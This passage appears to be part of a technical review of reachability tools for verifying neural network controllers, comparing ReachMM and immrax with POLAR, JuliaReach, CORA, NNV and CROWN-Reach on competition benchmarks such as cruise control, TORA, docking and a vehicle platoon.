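| TORA | 4 | 5.586 | 0.139 | 0.690 |

In the cruise control problem, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the car behind must keep a safe distance for five seconds. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the rear car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. ReachMM proved that the rear car keeps this distance, using the interconnection-based form. It was more than three times as fast as POLAR but slower than JuliaReach.

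In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks. The controller has two layers of 256 neurons, far more than in the other two problems. ReachMM was 180 times as fast as POLAR, but it proved the specification only from four separate starting sets.

These are probably the four small boxes that POLAR's developers used in the competition. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe those boxes as corners of the official starting set and list the problem as not fully verified. In the official set, each position coordinate ranges from 70 to 106 and each velocity from −0.28 to 0.28. Each of POLAR's boxes is 4 wide in position and 0.04 wide in velocity, so the four together fill about one part in 4,000 of the official set, and a proof for them doesn't cover the states in between. They do include some of the hardest starts.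 For example, with both coordinates at 70 and both velocities at 0.28, the spacecraft moves at 0.396, just under the limit of 0.403.

The journal paper's footnote that JuliaReach did not attempt this specification is also inaccurate. In 2022, JuliaReach's developers proved it in one second for a smaller box at the centre of the official set. That box has a sixteenth of the volume of one of POLAR's corner boxes.

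TORA is a cart on a spring, with a rotating arm that the controller uses to damp the cart's motion. The state has to reach a target region within five seconds. ReachMM needed several refinements. It combined the interconnection-based and interaction-based forms, linearised around four corners, and took Euler steps of 0.005 seconds. It also tracked the sum and difference of the cart's position and velocity, because bounds on these can cut unreachable corners off the box. ReachMM still took 40 times as long as POLAR and eight times as long as JuliaReach.

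The other tools do not seem to have been run with poor settings. In 2022, POLAR's developers reported times on their own machine of 1.9 seconds for cruise control, 0.14 seconds for TORA and an average of 57.4 seconds per docking box. POLAR was at least as fast in the journal paper's runs. However, POLAR and JuliaReach also bound the integration error, which ReachMM does not.

Jafarpour and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not verify the competition's other benchmarks, because the time horizons were long and over-approximation error built up. Some of the ten benchmarks in the 2022 competition, including the two pendulums and the airplane, have false specifications that no sound tool could prove. But CORA and POLAR both verified a unicycle-like car, the attitude control of a rigid body and a quadrotor with twelve state variables. ReachMM's three problems are therefore a favourable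 selection, and its times on them don't reflect the cases where its boxes grew too large to prove anything.

### A platoon with up to 200 state variables

The group's largest experiment is a line of vehicles moving in a plane. Each vehicle has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The first steers with a neural network that has two layers of 100 neurons. Every other vehicle uses a fixed formula to stay half a unit behind the one in front. All the vehicles have a smooth limit on their acceleration and experience small disturbances. Each starting position can vary by 0.025 in either direction along each axis, and the starting velocities are known exactly. The tools compute reachable sets for 1.5 seconds, with the following times in seconds:

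| State variables (vehicles) | JuliaReach | POLAR | Interaction-based | Interconnection-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (1 vehicle) | 0.22 | 9.35 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 16 (4 vehicles) | 12.6 | 14.2 | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| 36 (9 vehicles) | 59.9 | 43.4 | 3.14 | 0.57 |
| 80 (20 vehicles) | failed | 316 | 9.74 | 1.00 |
| 200 (50 vehicles) | failed | 4,256 | 46.4 | 2.42 |

JuliaReach was the fastest tool for a single vehicle, but its runtime rose steeply as the number of vehicles grew. At 80 or more state variables, it timed out or reached its maximum number of validation steps with every setting the authors tried. At 200 state variables, POLAR took 71 minutes; the interconnection-based form was about 1,760 times as fast, and the interaction-based form about 92 times as fast.

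A difference of this kind is plausible because the tools represent sets differently. A box in 200 variables takes 400 numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each variable. A Taylor model needs one polynomial for each state variable, and a full second-order polynomial in 200 variables has 20,301 coefficients, although tools can discard small terms. The interaction-based form scales less well than the interconnection-based form because the number of partial derivatives can grow with the square of the number of state variables.

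The experiment tests how ReachMM scales with the size of the plant, but not with the size or number of neural networks. Only the lead vehicle has a network, and its size stays the same as the platoon grows, so ReachMM makes the same number of CROWN calls for 50 vehicles as for one.

POLAR and JuliaReach also ran on a simplified model, without the disturbances or the limit on acceleration. This should have made the problem easier, so it doesn't explain their longer times. But Jafarpour and colleagues report no set sizes for either tool. They plot their own sets for nine vehicles, where the interaction-based form is generally tighter than the interconnection-based one. Without the same information for POLAR, a reader cannot tell how much tightness it gained from the extra time, or whether it could have run faster with looser settings.

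### Claims to beat the state of the art

In the journal paper's introduction, Jafarpour and colleagues claim that their method "beats the state-of-the-art methods" on several linear and nonlinear benchmarks. The double integrator is the one example that supports this for linear plants. The nonlinear results are mixed. On the three competition problems, ReachMM came second on cruise control, first on a restricted version of docking and last on TORA. When discussing these results, they call ReachMM's running time "comparable" with that of POLAR and JuliaReach, which is a fairer description. The platoon results support a claim about speed in high dimensions but not one about accuracy. The conference paper makes a narrower claim, that the method matches the best existing one for linear discretised systems, and the quadrotor's reachable sets support it.

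Harapanahalli and colleagues also say that JuliaReach, CORA, NNV and POLAR need too much computation for runtime verification, which means checking a system while it operates, but they don't time any of these tools. In the journal paper's own runs, JuliaReach analysed five seconds of cruise control in 0.255 seconds, and POLAR analysed five seconds of TORA in 0.139 seconds. ReachMM took more than five seconds to analyse the same five seconds of TORA.

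Neither the conference paper nor the journal paper includes timings for NNV or Verisig, so these experiments don't directly show that Coogan's method is faster than either. The 2022 competition allows a rough comparison with NNV. NNV's developers reported 18.6 seconds for cruise control and 77 minutes for the TORA controller that ReachMM verified in 5.6 seconds, after cutting the starting set into 768 boxes. They could not verify docking. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues caution that each team used its own machine, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain the gap on TORA. Verisig did not take part that year.

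## Results on shared hardware and from other groups

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) hosts a yearly competition in which each tool's developers choose its settings and every tool runs on the same server. This removes two weaknesses of the comparisons made by Coogan's group. The group entered immrax, the successor to ReachMM, in 2025 and 2026.

### How the competition works

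The category for neural network controllers had the same 12 benchmarks in both years. Besides cruise control, TORA and docking, they include two pendulums, an airplane, a quadrotor and a robot that drives around an obstacle. Some benchmarks have several versions, called instances, with different controllers or starting conditions, making 23 instances in all. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

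Each team submits its tool in a container, which packages the program with everything it needs to run. An automated system then runs the tool on a server (*ARCH-COMP25 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, 2025). The server has a 64-core processor, and its published specification lists no graphics processor (GPU).

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presents the first year's results, and Sasaki and colleagues present the second year's. Coogan and Harapanahalli co-wrote both reports with developers of the other tools. The authors say they don't intend to rank the tools, and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them. They also caution that a tool's programming language affects its running time even on shared hardware.

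For each instance, the reports give a running time and one of three verdicts: verified, falsified (the system can break its specification) or unknown. They plot many of the reachable sets but don't state their sizes. The verdicts are therefore the main evidence of how tight the sets are, since a tool whose sets are too loose cannot verify a true specification.

### What immrax adds to ReachMM

In *immrax*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) rebuilt the group's interval methods on JAX, a Python framework from Google. JAX can compile a numerical function, run it on many inputs at once and compute its derivatives. Like the group's earlier interval toolbox, immrax replaces each elementary operation with its interval version. The result is still a JAX function, so all three features work on it.

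To measure the gain in speed, Harapanahalli and colleagues returned to the car with the neural network controller and cut its starting set into different numbers of boxes. These are average times in seconds, using Euler's method:

| Starting boxes | ReachMM | immrax, ordinary processor | immrax, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 256 | 11.0 | 1.44 | 0.049 |
| 1,296 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 0.198 |

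On a CPU, immrax was four to eight times as fast as ReachMM. The GPU was slower than the CPU for a single box but about 56 times as fast for 1,296 boxes, because it can process them in parallel.

These times leave out compilation, which can take much longer than the calculation. In another experiment, Harapanahalli and colleagues used the derivatives of the box's corners to design a controller that swings up a pendulum despite a 2% error in the torque. Setup and compilation took 148 seconds, and the optimisation took 2.6 seconds.

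### Polytopes with turning faces

A box cannot turn with the states inside it, so the computed square in the earlier rotation example became 535 times as wide after one turn. In *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) instead use a polytope whose faces can turn. The polytope has a centre z, and each face k has a direction aₖ and an offset bₖ. A state x is inside if aₖ·(x − z) ≤ bₖ for every face.

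For a plant ẋ = f(x), the method updates all three together:

1. The centre follows the plant's own motion, so ż = f(z).
2. Each face turns according to ȧₖ = −Jᵀaₖ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the centre.
3. Each offset grows at least as fast as the largest value, over all states x on that face, of ȧₖ·(x − z) + aₖ·(f(x) − f(z)).

The third step moves the tilted face fast enough that no state can cross it, as the box method does for an upright face. The second step is meant to keep this movement small. Near the centre, f(x) − f(z) is approximately J(x − z), and turning the face cancels exactly the J(x − z) term.

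In a linear plant, no other terms remain, so the offsets stay constant. The square in the rotation example then turns with the true set and returns to its original size. In a nonlinear plant, second-order terms remain. Halving the width of the set cuts these terms to about a quarter, so the method works best on small sets.

Harapanahalli and Coogan prove that the polytope contains every reachable state if its faces meet some regularity conditions. The faces can turn according to any smooth rule, as long as their offsets change to compensate. If the faces stay aligned with the coordinate axes, the method reduces to the box method.

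The extra accuracy of polytopes requires more numbers. A box in 200 variables needs 400, while a polytope with 200 pairs of parallel faces needs 40,600: 200 for the centre, 40,000 for the directions and 400 for the offsets. ReachMM's large speed advantage on the platoon of vehicles came from using boxes, so it may not carry over to polytopes.

Harapanahalli and Coogan demonstrate the polytopes on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables. immrax followed a thin box of starting states for a little over one cycle in 0.0076 seconds, not counting compilation. As in the group's earlier work, they integrate the equations numerically without bounding the integration error.

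That example has no neural network. For the competition, the group combined the polytopes with a version of CROWN that places parallel lines above and below each neuron's curve. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 2, the lines could be ⅔(y + 1) and ⅔y. The upper and lower bounds on the whole network then share one matrix C, so the method can treat the network as a linear controller with a bounded error.

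### Running times in 2026

Four tools took part in 2026, and all four verified the following instances. Times are in seconds.

| Instance | immrax | JuliaReach | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.120 | 0.492 | 2.920 | 3.176 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 0.040 | 0.115 | 5.851 | 2.356 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 0.043 | 0.146 | 7.053 | 4.730 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 32.636 | 7.576 | 22.461 | 2.271 |

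immrax used boxes and the interconnection-based form for cruise control, and polytopes for the other three. On cruise control and TORA it was three to four times as fast as JuliaReach and at least 24 times as fast as CROWN-Reach and CORA.

On the navigation benchmark, immrax was the slowest of the four tools and took 14 times as long as CORA. The benchmark requires a robot to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The robust controller was trained on whole sets of states rather than single points, which makes it easier to verify. immrax still had to cut the starting set into 225 cells, while CROWN-Reach used 25. Each cell took immrax only about 0.15 seconds, but the total was high because there were so many.

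immrax's lead over JuliaReach is less secure than it looks in the table. In 2025, on the same server, immrax took 0.020 seconds for TORA with the tanh controller and JuliaReach took 0.357 seconds, a ratio of 18. A year later the ratio was 3, because JuliaReach's developers had rewritten part of their code and immrax's time had doubled. Sasaki and colleagues describe immrax's times as broadly comparable between the two years, so the doubling may just be normal variation in very short runs. immrax's times probably also exclude compilation, which usually takes far longer than 0.04 seconds for such a program.

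### Continuous feedback instead of sample-and-hold

These times are hard to compare mainly because immrax solved different problems from the other tools. In almost all the benchmarks, the controller reads the state at fixed times and holds its output constant in between (sample-and-hold). The sampling period is 0.1 seconds for cruise control and 0.5 seconds for the two TORA controllers in the table. immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the control changes continuously with the state.

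A proof that a loop is safe under continuous feedback doesn't show that it is safe when the controller updates only at intervals. For example, suppose the plant is ẋ = u, the controller is u = −10x, and the state starts at x = 1. Under continuous feedback, the state shrinks steadily towards zero. If the controller updates only every 0.25 seconds, its first output is −10, which takes the state from 1 to −1.5. The next output takes it to 2.25, and its magnitude keeps growing.

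In the competition, replacing sample-and-hold with continuous feedback reversed the result for the single pendulum. The controller must bring the pendulum's angle to between 0 and 1 radian by 0.5 seconds and keep it there until 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this with sample-and-hold. Under continuous feedback, immrax's developers found a simulated run from the upper corner of the starting set that was still outside the safe range at 0.5 seconds. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems.

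It is unclear whether immrax verified or falsified attitude control, a benchmark about a rotating rigid body. The 2026 report lists it as falsified in the table of immrax's results but as verified in the accompanying text. The 2025 report contains the same mismatch. According to that report's discussion section, immrax found counterexamples on both this benchmark and the single pendulum.

The text is more likely to be right. To falsify a specification, a tool has to find an actual run that breaks it, not just an over-approximation that touches the unsafe set. The reports describe such a run for the pendulum but not for attitude control. The benchmark's description may have caused the confusion, because it says that the system should avoid the unsafe set and then that the aim is to show that this specification "does not hold".

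It is hard to tell whether continuous feedback made immrax's task easier. Continuous feedback lets the method cancel the control against the current state, which tends to give tighter sets. But the method must then update the network's bounds continuously as the state changes, whereas a sample-and-hold tool needs new bounds only at each control update, which happens ten times in five seconds of TORA.

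The restriction comes from the current software rather than from interval methods in general. ReachMM handled sample-and-hold in the group's 2023 runs, though it was slower than JuliaReach on cruise control and TORA.

### How many problems each tool solved

immrax appears on far fewer instances than the other tools:

| Tool (2026) | Instances listed | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
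| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

These counts follow the report's tables, which list attitude control as falsified for immrax. CORA's total includes a cart-pole problem that it verified only for a smaller starting set, 40% as wide in each dimension.

The totals somewhat exaggerate the difference. Eight of the 23 instances come from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark that runs in discrete time and switches between nine networks. CORA and JuliaReach don't support this directly, so their developers wrote special programs for it. Without this benchmark, the totals are 15 for CORA, 14 for CROWN-Reach, 13 for JuliaReach and 6 for immrax. The report doesn't say whether immrax failed on the remaining instances or its developers didn't try them.

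The quadrotor and docking benchmarks show that the other tools have limits too. The quadrotor has twelve state variables and must climb to a narrow range of altitudes and stay there. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set one-hundredth as wide as the official one in each of the six dimensions that vary, and so a trillionth of the volume.

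immrax has no result for the quadrotor, although ReachMM handled a platoon with 200 state variables. The number of variables is only one source of difficulty. The platoon started from a much narrower range of positions, with exactly known velocities, and ran for 1.5 seconds rather than five.

No tool verified docking for the full starting set. JuliaReach verified it for half the official range of each velocity, or a quarter of the set's volume. That is still far more than the four small boxes that ReachMM verified in 2023. CROWN-Reach and immrax have no listed result.

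Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. But CORA's developers report that their reachable set "explodes over time", which would be a problem even with a simpler specification.

### NNV and Verisig

NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. The 2025 competition therefore provides a direct comparison with immrax on the same server, with the same caveat about continuous feedback. Both tools verified four instances:

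| Instance (2025) | immrax (s) | NNV (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.066 | 26.751 |
| TORA, tanh controller | 0.020 | 63.521 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 0.023 | 118.312 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 42.384 | 405.291 |

immrax was about 10 times as fast on navigation, 400 times on cruise control, and 3,000 to 5,000 times on TORA. Much of the difference on TORA comes from splitting. NNV cut the starting set into 768 cells for the tanh controller and 384 for the sigmoid controller, or an average of 0.08 and 0.31 seconds per cell. immrax's developers mention no splitting on TORA. NNV's sets thus appear to have been too loose to verify TORA in one piece, and this accounts for more of the gap than the speed of each run.

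NNV nevertheless solved more instances in the competition, 15 to immrax's six. One of NNV's 15 was a third TORA problem, with a ReLU controller and a horizon of 20 seconds. NNV verified it in 25 seconds, while JuliaReach took 232 seconds that year and immrax had no listed result. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute NNV's unknown results to its conservative approach.

There is no such comparison for Verisig. It entered an earlier edition of the competition but not the 2025 or 2026 editions, and immrax first entered in 2025. One could try to compare Verisig with Coogan's tools indirectly, through a third tool such as POLAR. If POLAR were five times as fast as Verisig on one computer, and ReachMM three times as fast as POLAR on another, multiplying the ratios would give an estimate that ReachMM is 15 times as fast as Verisig.

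The competition's results show why this calculation is unreliable. The ratio between two tools' times depends heavily on the problem, and also on the version of each tool. NNV took between 10 and 5,000 times as long as immrax on the same server, depending on the problem. JuliaReach's time on the long TORA problem fell from 232 to 66 seconds in a year, with no change of hardware. Using different computers also distorts the ratio, because a tool that can use many processor cores gains more from a 64-core server than one that can't. Older Verisig times can show roughly what the tool could handle, but not how much slower or faster it is than Coogan's method.

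### How outside groups describe immrax

Two other research groups discussed immrax in 2026 when presenting their own new tools. Shen and Chou (2026), who also work at Georgia Tech but are not part of Coogan's group, present DiffReach in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. DiffReach combines simple Taylor models with CROWN and, like immrax, uses JAX. Unlike immrax, it bounds the integration error. It also supports sample-and-hold control.

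Shen and Chou describe immrax as relying on "conservative interval propagation", which is accurate for its boxes but not for its polytopes. They also group it with tools designed mainly for offline verification rather than for learning and online planning, although Harapanahalli and colleagues had already used immrax's derivatives to design the pendulum controller.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a tool for discrete-time loops. It joins all the time steps of a run into one network-like graph and computes bounds through the whole graph. This preserves relationships between states at different times, which a method loses when it encloses the states in a new set at every step. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem and works on the parts in parallel on a GPU.

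Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over existing tools. They group immrax with CROWN-Reach as tools that analyse the network and the plant separately, which helps with large networks but requires moving between two kinds of bounds.

Comparing immrax with other tools in discrete time would avoid the mismatch over sample-and-hold, because the control would change only once per step for every tool. But Coogan's method would lose the advantage of bounding the motion only on the faces of a box, since a state could jump out from anywhere inside it.
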